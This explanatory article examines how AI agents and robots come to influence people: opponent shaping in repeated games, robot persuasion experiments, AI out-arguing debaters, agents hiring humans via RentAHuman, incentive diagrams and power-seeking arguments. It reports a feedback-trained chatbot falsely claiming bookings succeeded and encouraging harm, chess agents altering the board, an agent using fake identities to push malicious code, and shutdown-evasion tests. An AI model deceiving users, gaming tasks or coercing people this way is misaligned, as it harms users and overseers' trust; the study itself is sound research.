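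Each training trial ran five games in parallel, with five episodes per game and 20 rounds per episode. The ordinary learner received only the previous round as input and updated itself after every episode. The shaper also received a running count of every outcome in the trial so far, and updated itself only when the trial ended. It could therefore track how its partner's behaviour changed between episodes, and its reward covered the whole trial.

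The researchers used five games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection 1 each, and defecting against a cooperator 4 to 0.
- In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses one if they differ.
- In chicken, two players who both go straight lose 5 each, and one who goes straight against a swerving player earns 3 to the other's 1.
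- In the stag hunt, both earn 4 if they hunt the stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing.
- The last game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper alone earned 6, instead of 3, for mutual cooperation.

After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average points per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
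| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the first three games, the shaper took almost everything available. The chicken game most resembles a merge, since a collision is the worst result for both players. When two ordinary learners played, one learned to swerve for the other, and either was likely to be the one that swerved. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and its partner learned to swerve almost every time.

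The prisoner's dilemma result goes beyond extortion. With these payoffs, an extortioner can earn at most about 3.67 points per round under Press and Dyson's formula, and the shaper got 3.96. Its partner could have earned at least 1 point by always defecting, yet it kept cooperating for 0.10. An extorted partner gets a poor deal but still gains by cooperating, whereas this partner had learned to act against its own interest, which a better learner might have noticed.

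Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave an ordinary learner a count of past outcomes within the current episode, and it still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and about zero in matching pennies. In chicken, its results depended on how the two players happened to start, while the shaper succeeded against partners that started with very different behavior. But all the players were versions of one small model, and the games had only two moves.

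The players also could not talk, whereas deployed language-model agents can send one another messages. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents in a test joined an attack after exchanging messages. This shows coordination but not necessarily influence, because agents that already had the same aim could have shared information and acted together without changing what any of them wanted to do. Showing influence would require knowing what the agents would have done without the messages and who gained from the difference.

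### What decides between cooperation and exploitation

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested two versions of the prisoner's dilemma that differ only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. When that payoff was 3, the shaper could get 4 by exploiting a cooperative partner, and it trained its partner to be exploited. When the payoff was 6, the shaper trained its partner to cooperate, and the partner's score rose from 1.00 to 2.86. In the stag hunt, too, the shaper could get its highest payoff only if its partner also did well. The shaper teaches its partner whatever benefits the shaper, so the payoffs largely determine whether the partner gains.

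Garcia Segura and colleagues found that rewarding the shaper for the total that both players earn, an obvious remedy, moved the game's equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. With that reward, the shaper does better by cooperating even with a partner that exploits it.

What a shaper learns also depends on its partner's abilities. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) summarises the two ways of training Lu and colleagues' method. Shapers trained against naive learners commonly learn to exploit them, while two shapers trained against each other learn to reciprocate. A naive learner will adapt to almost anything the shaper does, but another shaper can reduce the reward for exploiting it.

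In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied advantage alignment to a simulated economy of five companies and three investors facing climate risk. They first made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective as in the original simulator, because otherwise there was no conflict between private and common interest. Compared with ordinary learners, agents using advantage alignment spent less on protection and ended with more total wealth and the same climate risk.

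Part of the reason is that, early in training, an agent's estimate of its own prospects lags behind its improving policy, so events keep turning out better than it expects. Its recent total is then positive, and the formula favours actions that help others. This bias fades as the estimates catch up. All the companies learned through one shared policy, and all the investors through another, so the study shows what happens when every agent shapes the others, but gives little evidence about what happens when only one company does.

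### When both sides shape

If both robots in the corridor demand three times the other's surplus, both demands can be met only if each robot scores 1. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, who study the mathematics of evolution, raised this problem in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an online discussion of the original paper. A successful strategy spreads, so extortioners meet each other more often, and neither gains anything extra when they do. In the same discussion, Dyson pointed to a computer tournament where an extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score, while a generous one won few matches but had a high total score. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) also argues that an extortioner's advantage would be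 short-lived in an evolving population.

Press suggested that two players who both understand the mathematics can do better if each fixes the other's score at 3. For instance, X could give way with probability 1, 0.8, 0.3 or 0.2 after the four outcomes, in the order of the earlier table. If Y then always pushes, X gives way half the time, and Y averages $(5+1)/2 = 3$, the same as it would get by always giving way. Neither robot can gain by cheating, and either can lower the other's score if its own drops. Press called this arrangement an enforceable treaty. However, a robot that follows it unconditionally averages only 0.5 against a partner that always pushes.

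LOLA agents face a different difficulty, because each assumes the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", since each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), this can make LOLA fail, because each agent acts as if the other will comply.

Reasoning one level further does not necessarily help. Foerster and colleagues built an agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA, and it scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, lower than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA agents scored against each other. Lu and colleagues first trained their shapers mostly against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other shapers. By the end, the shapers reciprocated and scored higher with each other than pairs of LOLA agents did.

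### From small games to robots

None of these experiments used a physical robot, and several of their conditions would be hard to meet on a road. The games had known payoffs and usually two players, who played each other repeatedly. A robot car may meet another company's fleet often but a particular car only once. If the fleet trains its next policy on a million merges and the car trying to influence it took part in 1,000 of them, that car was involved in only 0.1% of the training data. Other cars would also benefit, because a fleet that learns to yield will yield to them too, unless it can tell the cars apart.

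A shaper also needs to practice against a partner that learns the way the real one does. One ShapeLLM trial contains 500 rounds, and training takes many trials. In the game of chicken, both players lose 5 points whenever neither swerves, but nothing is damaged. A car would have to practice in simulation, and if the simulated partner learned differently from the real one, what the car learned might not work on the road.

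Shaping is most plausible between two large fleets in the same city. Their cars would meet thousands of times a day, each fleet would retrain on its own records, and each company could change how all its cars behave at once. A fleet that never backed off might then train the other to yield without either company intending it. The second company might not notice if it compared its new policy with the old one only on its own reward, which would have risen, and not also on how often its cars yielded.

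## Asking, paying and persuading people

A delivery robot with a parcel for someone in a locked block of flats needs help from a resident who is on her way in. It can ask her to hold the door, offer her money, advise her that letting it in is safe, appeal to her feelings or tell her something false. These methods all depend on the resident understanding a message and then deciding what to do, whereas a car that cuts in leaves a driver little time to do anything but brake.

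Suppose she lets the robot in if

$$m + w > c + qL$$

where $m$ is the payment, $w$ is how much better she feels for helping than for refusing, $c$ is the effort, $q$ is her estimate of the probability that the robot is dangerous, and $L$ is the harm it would do if it were. Say there is no payment, $w$ is 2, $c$ is 1, $q$ is 0.5% and $L$ is 1,000. Helping is worth 2 to her and costs 1 + 5 = 6, so she shuts the door.

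A payment of 5 or an emotional appeal that raises $w$ from 2 to 7 would each bring the left side to 7, which is enough. Advice that lowers her estimate of the danger to 0.05% is also enough, because it cuts the right side to 1.5. A request alone changes the numbers little, but it makes her aware that she could help.

A false statement can lower $q$ just as sound advice does. But if the true probability is still 0.5%, she unknowingly accepts an expected cost of 6 in return for 2. If the robot had paid her 5 instead, she would have taken the same risk knowingly and gained on average.

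| Method | What it changes | What lets her refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Which options she is aware of | She can say no, at the cost of some awkwardness |
| Payment | What helping is worth to her | She can turn the money down, if she can afford to |
| Advice | Her beliefs about what will happen | She can check it against other evidence |
| Emotional appeal | How she feels about helping or refusing | She can recognise the appeal and discount the feeling |
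| False statement | Her beliefs, by making them less accurate | She has to discover that it is false |

Feelings are harder to check than facts. The resident can ask to see a delivery note, but if a robot pleads with her not to leave it in the rain, or not to switch it off, no document will tell her how sorry to feel. (A method that is hard to refuse is not always wrongful, which is a separate question.)

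### A robot at a dormitory door

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a university experiment in which a robot waited outside a student dormitory with controlled access and asked passers-by to help it get in. In other trials, it waited inside and asked people to let it out.

| Whom the robot asked | How many helped |
|---|---|
| Individuals, to let it out | 4 of 10 (40%) |
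| Individuals, to let it in | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Groups, to let it in | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Individuals, to let it in as a food-delivery robot | 16 of 21 (76%) |

In the last row, the robot posed as a courier for Robot Grub, a start-up that Booth and colleagues invented. The disguise got it in about four times as often as a plain request. The samples are small, but if the disguise had made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. The difference between how often people let the robot out and how often they let it in could easily be chance.

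Groups may have helped more because people feel safer in company, but a group also needs only one member to open the door. If each person had a 19% chance of helping, as individuals did, and decided independently, a group of three would let the robot in 46% of the time and a group of six 71% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a robot that asked people one at a time would have a 56% chance of getting in by the fourth person and an 87% chance by the tenth. One resident's refusal therefore does little to protect the building if the robot can wait for the next person.

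Eight individuals and seven groups identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, but 13 of these 15 still helped it. They may have thought a bomb was very unlikely, or they may not have seriously considered the possibility until the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access, according to ISPR's news item about the experiment, *Study: Do humans trust robots too much?* People's beliefs about how autonomous the robot was did not predict whether they helped it.

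### Following a robot through smoke

An earlier experiment, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), tested whether people would follow a robot's advice in a simulated emergency. Each participant followed a guide robot during an ordinary task, and then the researchers released artificial smoke and set off fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, although half had seen it guide badly a few minutes before. In further tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

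Thirteen people followed a robot that had already failed. The result is striking but imprecise, since it is consistent with as many as a fifth of people refusing. The emergency also seems to matter. Computerworld (2016) reported that without it, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. People normally reject bad advice by checking it, and smoke and alarms leave little time for that. Some participants may also have guessed that the fire was staged and followed the robot because they trusted the researchers.

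In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Alan Wagner still held that people tend to overtrust robots, but he worked on the 2016 experiment, so this is not independent confirmation. Both experiments are about a decade old and predate chatbots that can argue fluently. They show how people respond to a simple request or instruction, not whether a robot could talk someone out of a refusal.

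### Why AI systems out-argue experts

Much stronger evidence about argument comes from experiments without robots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first released in June 2026, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which of the two they were talking to.

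The next table gives the average change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with people who had chatted to an AI system about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

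The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards but were not significantly more persuasive.

The AI systems' advantage came from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across groups of persuaders, while the number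 of accurate claims explained only 75%.

Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), which makes it hard for people to reject false statements by noticing that they are false. The number of claims adds to the difficulty, because a resident who can question one claim about a parcel can't check 37 in a quarter of an hour.

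In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. The stakes were low. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Changes in political attitudes also faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

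*Artificial Influence* (2023) suggested other reasons why AI might out-persuade people, such as its ability to choose among many draft replies, its lack of a reputation to protect and the fact that it never gets tired. None of these was enough for the slowed-down AI to out-persuade the debaters in a short conversation. Not getting tired could matter more at a locked door, because the robot can keep asking until somebody says yes.

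### What a body might add

A talking robot would lose much of the AI's advantage in how much it can say, because a human canvasser speaks just as fast. At a typical 150 words a minute, one of the AI's average messages would take about two minutes to say aloud. The robot could show the text on a screen, but the resident would have to stand there and read it.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people's persuasiveness may rise or fall in speech or face to face, where rapport and "embodied empathy" may count for more. They also cite two recent studies that cast doubt on a large effect. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and the other found that attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Both studies concern people seen on a screen, so they are only indirect evidence about a machine in the same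 room.

The dormitory and evacuation experiments used robots with bodies but didn't isolate the effect of the body. Booth and colleagues varied the robot's disguise and whom it approached. To measure the body's effect, they would also have needed to make the same request through a loudspeaker beside the door, for example.

### Hiring people through RentAHuman

Software without a body can pay people to act for it. In February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can advertise tasks, choose workers and pay them. Agents connect through a programming interface (API) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside tools.

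RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, offers people who will inspect a shopfront, collect a package, document an event or hold a sign on a busy corner. The customer sets the task, the place and the required proof, such as a photograph, and the site holds the payment until the customer approves the proof. According to Semafor, one agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

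The company claims a large workforce, but its figures don't show how many people have done a job. According to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*, soon after the launch it claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, which is about 1,000 workers for each agent. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo claims 500,000 users within two weeks, and by December the home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

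Independent counts are much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every listing they could find on 20 February and got 303, while the home page advertised 12,049 "bounties", the site's word for paid tasks. The site was probably counting places for workers, since one listing can seek hundreds of people and the 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total. Workers had filled 295 of these places, or 2.4%, though the paper elsewhere gives a fill rate of 0.8%. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had filled no places.

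Workers' accounts are consistent with this. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a similar experience in which the reporter earned nothing.

### How many of the customers are agents

Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings came through the API or MCP. One account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation. However, a person can write a script that posts listings or may approve what an agent posts, so these listings don't show that agents acted on their own. The count could also leave out agents that used the ordinary website through a browser.

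*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) used the site's labels instead. It covered 779 task listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 (87%) were labelled as human, 72 (9%) as an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Nobody has verified the labels, and in February the site had labelled 300 of Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings as human. The two shares therefore measure different things, and neither measures how often an agent decided for itself that it needed a person.

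Nearly half (48.5%) of the listings YeckehZaare collected required physical action. The share was 75.0% among listings with an agent or bot label and 44.7% among those with a human label, which would make sense if agents mainly hire people for what software can't do. But the 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names, so a few busy accounts could have produced the difference. More than half of all the listings had been cancelled by the time he collected them.

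Pérez Colomé (2026) called the site's success "symbolic for now" in *Hire a human*, an El País article published that October. Liteplo told the newspaper that people who run or use agents post most of the listings, and that the jobs are still basic. In one of them, someone stood in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". Peter Weiler, an artist who was trying out the site, paid the $70 fee.

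The evidence so far shows that an agent can hire someone to act in the physical world, and that a few agents probably have, but it doesn't yet show a large market in which agents direct human labour.

### What a hired person can know

Another listing that El País described paid €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing gave no reason for the task, but somebody did it. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see a description of the task but not its purpose, and cannot reliably tell whether a person or a machine is hiring them.

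The customer may learn far more about the worker than the worker learns about the customer. In YeckehZaare's count, customers asked for proof of identity in 30.9% of listings and for photographs in 37.1%. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises an agent as a person. A worker whose customer is an agent may therefore struggle to claim unpaid wages, and would have to find whoever is behind the agent.

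Dividing a plan among several people hides it further. Suppose one plan in 10,000 on such a site is a burglary, and that two errands, photographing a building's side entrance and noting when its staff leave, are each 50 times as common in burglaries as in harmless plans. A worker who does one of these errands should put the chance of a burglary at about 0.5%, which she might reasonably ignore. If she did both, and the two clues were independent, she should put it at about 20%. If an agent gives each errand to a different worker, even careful workers would each put the chance at only about 0.5%.

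Real listings can be just as hard to interpret. Seven of those that Mehta and Deshkumar collected asked workers to phone a public library and report the answers to an automated system. The researchers classed these as reconnaissance, but a worker could as easily have thought they were checks on opening hours, and the listings don't include enough information to tell which they were.

A person who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot may also not know what its operator told it to argue for, or even that it was trying to persuade her. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build the most persuasive systems could gain influence by choosing which positions those systems argue for.

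Even a worker who suspects something has limited power to stop it. A typical listing in February had 29 applications, so the customer could easily replace anyone who refused. Refusal is more effective when the person controls something the agent needs. In a security test described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. The maintainer could also inspect the code, whereas a worker in Porto who is told to walk in circles has only the instruction to judge by.

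## Why a system may influence people without being told to

Engineers asked for much of the influence described so far, but Sadigh's robot car would also merge in front of a driver when its reward covered only its own goal. The car had an incentive to influence. A system has this incentive when it would score higher by changing another actor, whether or not anyone intended it.

A short argument suggests that such cases will be common. It has four premises:

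1. The system's reward depends on what other actors do.
2. Its actions can change what they do.
3. Changing them is sometimes cheaper than working around them.
4. Training or planning finds the options that earn the most reward.

If all four hold, the system will influence people unless something prevents it. None of them requires the system to be conscious or hostile, or to have any concept of a person.

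### Where the argument could fail

A reward can depend on people without mentioning them, as the merging car's does, so the argument usually still applies when a designer writes a reward that leaves other people out. It doesn't apply to machines that don't depend on anyone, such as a welding robot in a locked cage. It applies most clearly to a home robot that earns reward from its owner's ratings, since all of that reward comes through a person.

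Machines also differ in how much they can change what people do. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) list four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They argue that a system with little effect on people will probably have no incentive to change them, while one that can influence them easily often will. People may also stop responding, as drivers did once they had learned to get past a car that drove assertively. But a robot on a busy pavement, which only needs each person to step aside for a second, keeps meeting people who have never seen it before.

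Influencing people also has drawbacks, and a system may do better to work around them. Suppose a pedestrian is blocking a delivery robot. Going round her takes 4 seconds. Creeping forward takes 2 seconds if she steps aside and 10 if she doesn't, because the robot then has to back up and go round anyway. If she steps aside with probability $p$, creeping forward takes $10 - 8p$ seconds on average, so it is faster only when more than three-quarters of people step aside. The same robot would therefore creep forward among patient commuters but go round people absorbed in their phones.

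The comparison also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that a shorter planning horizon can remove some incentives to influence people and create others. A robot that plans ten seconds ahead has no reason to start anything whose benefits come later, such as teaching residents over several weeks to hold doors for it. However, it will also ignore later harms, such as a complaint from an annoyed pedestrian the next day. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system that plans a single step ahead always shows clickbait, because it counts the immediate clicks but not the later loss of trust. No planning horizon is certain to remove every such incentive.

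Even a strong incentive has no effect if the system never finds the option the incentive favours. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that a system may miss this option because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training settles on a different strategy that is good enough. For example, a robot that has never crept towards a pedestrian has no record of her stepping aside. A planner with a model of human behaviour can predict how people will respond without such a record, which is how Sadigh's car came to reverse at an intersection.

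Systems can also learn such options through training, at least in text. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a chatbot that had already been through safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, its booking tool failed, and users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it told them so. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. It picked up harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, even though the method explored only by sampling replies at random.

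In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot also learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, it learned to recognise them from clues about their personalities and behaved properly with everyone else. The users were language models, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected harmful replies to earn good ratings. The study therefore shows that training can discover ways of influencing users that earn good ratings, but not how often these would earn good ratings from real users. A robot might discover fewer ways to influence people, because each trial takes longer and a bad one can hurt somebody.

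### Following the arrows to the reward

An engineer can look for a system's incentives before training it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of what affects what. A diagram has a decision node for the system's choice, utility nodes for its reward and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision node shows what the system can observe when it chooses.

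The system may have an instrumental control incentive on something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. In the merge, a path runs from the car's move, through the driver's speed, to the car's reward, so the car may have an incentive to control her speed. The car has no incentive to control the weather, because it cannot change the weather, even though the weather affects its reward. It also has no incentive to control her passenger's mood, which it can change but which does not affect its reward.

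The exact definition asks whether the decision's effect *through* that thing makes a difference. Let $X$ be the driver's response, $U$ the car's reward and $o$ what the car observes. Let $X_d$ be how she would have responded if the car had chosen $d$. The car has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every best policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

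where $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the car would get if it followed its best policy but she responded as she would have to $d$. With the payoffs used earlier for the merge, the best policy is to merge, she brakes and the car gets 5. If the car merged but she behaved as she would have if it had waited, she would hold her speed and it would get −100. The two numbers differ, so the incentive exists.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the method with a recommender system that changes users' opinions to get more clicks, but it works equally well for a delivery robot at a locked block of flats. Suppose the robot loses a point for each minute a delivery takes, and has these options:

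| What the robot does | Minutes taken | Score from the measured time | Score from the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands aside until a resident lets it in | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Blocks the door until a resident lets it in | 3 | −3 | −10 |
| Takes the parcel to a locker round the corner | 6 | −6 | −6 |

In the diagram, arrows run from the robot's behaviour to the resident's response, from her response to the score, and from the robot's behaviour directly to the score. When the company uses measured times, one path to the score runs through the resident, and the robot scores highest by blocking the door.

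Now suppose the company instead scores the robot on a predicted time, using a model trained only on deliveries where robots stood aside. The model predicts 10 minutes at the front door, whether or not this robot blocks it. This removes the arrow from the resident's response to the score, so the robot no longer has an incentive to change her response. The arrow from the robot's own behaviour to the score remains, so the robot still has a reason to be quick and goes to the locker. Researchers call an objective that leaves out a chosen path a path-specific objective.

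The prediction must describe people the robot has not influenced. If the company later retrained the model on deliveries where robots had blocked the door, the model would learn that blocking takes 3 minutes, and the incentive would return. A drawback of the new score is that the robot may go to the locker even when a resident happens to be holding the door open, because the model does not account for her help.

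A diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. It looks the same whether 1% or 99% of residents give in to a robot that blocks the door. Its conclusions also depend on having the right arrows. An engineer who forgets that customers talk to one another will miss any path that runs through their conversations. Removing an incentive doesn't rule out side effects. A robot that gains nothing by blocking doors may still stop in a doorway because it is lost.

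### When the robot changes the person who judges it

It is much harder to cut the arrow when people's opinions are supposed to count. A home robot's reward has to depend on what its owner wants if its job is to help her, but living with the robot may change what she wants. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues represents this by allowing the reward function itself to change. An ordinary model of decision-making has a state $s$, an action $a$ and one fixed reward function. Theirs adds $\theta$, which stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how she judges the robot, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule

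$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability of each possible next state of the world and of the person, so the robot's action can change both. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and two of them may score the same action very differently.

In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. A nudge leaves her energised at the next step, and doing nothing leaves her tired. Her judgment of each action depends on which state she is in:

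| | Do nothing | Nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana's score | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana's score | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the trainer's reward at each step is Diana's score at that moment. The first nudge loses 100 points because she is still tired, and each later nudge gains 100. Over $n$ steps, constant nudging totals $100n - 200$ points and doing nothing totals $10n$. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 points to 0), but nudging is better over three (100 to 30). A trainer that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore change her, even though she strongly objects at first.

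Many people would welcome such a trainer. But the paper uses the same numbers for Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea beforehand, though afterwards he would want to see more conspiracy theories. Someone who approves of nudging Diana may well want the system to leave Bob alone, but no general formula based on these numbers can treat the two cases differently.

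The difference must come from a judgment about whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that judgment, all of which have drawbacks.

| Whose preferences count | What it costs |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Hers at the start | The system may hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
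| Those she would have had without the system | It cannot help her to improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Hers at each moment, provided they change only as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Hers now, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable, and quick influence such as clickbait still pays |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
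| All those she could come to have, acting only if none of them would prefer inaction | Doing nothing may be the only action allowed |

If Diana starts out tired and Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracies, the system leaves both of them alone under five of the eight rules, which protects Bob but doesn't help Diana. Under the two rules that go by preferences at each moment or at the end, it changes them both. Under the remaining rule, the decision is up to whoever picks the correct preferences.

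The predicted delivery score resembles the rule that uses a person's initial preferences, since both judge the robot by people as they were before it influenced them. This does little harm when the prediction is about how soon someone will open a door. But a robot that looked after someone for ten years according to her initial preferences would keep serving wishes she had long since given up.

Carroll and colleagues also apply the problem to a robot and a person cooking together in a video game. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person starts out enjoying only the plates, but comes to enjoy whatever she does more of. A soup gives her 1 point of enjoyment if she likes only plates and up to 3 if she likes only onions, on top of 25 points for the soup itself. If the robot goes by her enjoyment at each moment, it has an incentive to stand in front of the plates until she gives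 up and carries onions. If it goes by her preferences at the start, it has an incentive to keep her away from the onions in case she starts to like them. (This is a worked-out scenario and not an experiment, so it shows what the best strategy would be, not what a trained robot would learn.)

### Does almost any goal favour influence?

In the cases so far, influence has helped because of something particular to the task, such as a locked door. A stronger claim is that power helps with almost any goal, so very different systems would tend to seek it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the underlying idea mainly to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk. They argued that some intermediate goals are "convergent", because achieving them raises the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. The usual example is staying switched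 on, since a robot cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. Money, information and control over other people could be useful in the same way.

Tarsney makes the idea precise by imagining that an agent's final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. An intermediate goal is convergent if most agents with goals drawn this way would do better by pursuing it. Suppose a robot must choose between a corridor that leads to three rooms and one that leads to a single room, and each room is equally likely to be the one it most wants to reach. It will choose the corridor with three rooms 75% of the time, so an observer can reasonably predict its choice without knowing its goal. If each corridor led to two rooms, an observer could not predict the choice by counting rooms.

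Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Other philosophers are more sceptical. Tarsney reports that J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some intermediate goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them, and that David Thorstad argues that the mathematical results in this area don't prove what they are claimed to prove.

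Even if power is useful for most goals, most systems may not seek it on a dangerous scale. To do so, a system must have goals large enough to benefit from a great deal of power, and it must pursue that power even when the results are extreme. A robot with one parcel to deliver could slightly improve its chances by buying the building. But if it learned its goal from ordinary deliveries, that goal may cover only ordinary ways of delivering a parcel. The robot would then treat a permanently locked door as a failed delivery, not as a reason to buy the building.

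This restriction may not last. Goals learned on small tasks can grow, as they did in human beings, who evolved in small groups, yet some of whom now try to change the whole world. Companies also have commercial reasons to give machines broader and longer jobs. A system that runs a city's deliveries for a year could make far more use of money, allies and favourable rules than a robot with 20 minutes to deliver one parcel.

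The restriction to large goals doesn't protect people from a robot with a narrow, short task, because the four-premise argument also applies to small goals. It applies, for example, when a robot needs to get through a locked door and a resident has the key. Such a robot has little reason to seek lasting power over anyone, but it may have plenty of reason to block a doorway or push into a lane.

A short task can also have longer-term effects through training. A merge may take ten seconds, but a company may retrain its cars every month on millions of merges. If pushing in teaches local drivers to yield, cars that push in will receive more reward in the next month's data, and training will strengthen the habit even though no car planned more than a few seconds ahead.

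### From an incentive to a habit

An incentive is a property of a task and its reward, while a disposition is a trained system's tendency to behave in a certain way. A system can have an incentive without the matching disposition if training never finds the behaviour that earns more reward. Imitation can also produce a disposition when there is no incentive for it. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2023 that language models can pick up manipulation by imitating human text that contains it. A driving system trained to copy human drivers could likewise learn to push in, even if no reward ever favoured it.

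Recent tests have looked for dispositions of this kind in language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which AI agents played chess against a much stronger program. The agents occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play. This unintended option was easier than playing better chess, but it did not involve changing another actor's behaviour.

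In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of a small open language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved during its later training. The tasks tested for behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking computers, self-copying and deceiving people. Another language model judged whether each answer expressed reasoning of this kind.

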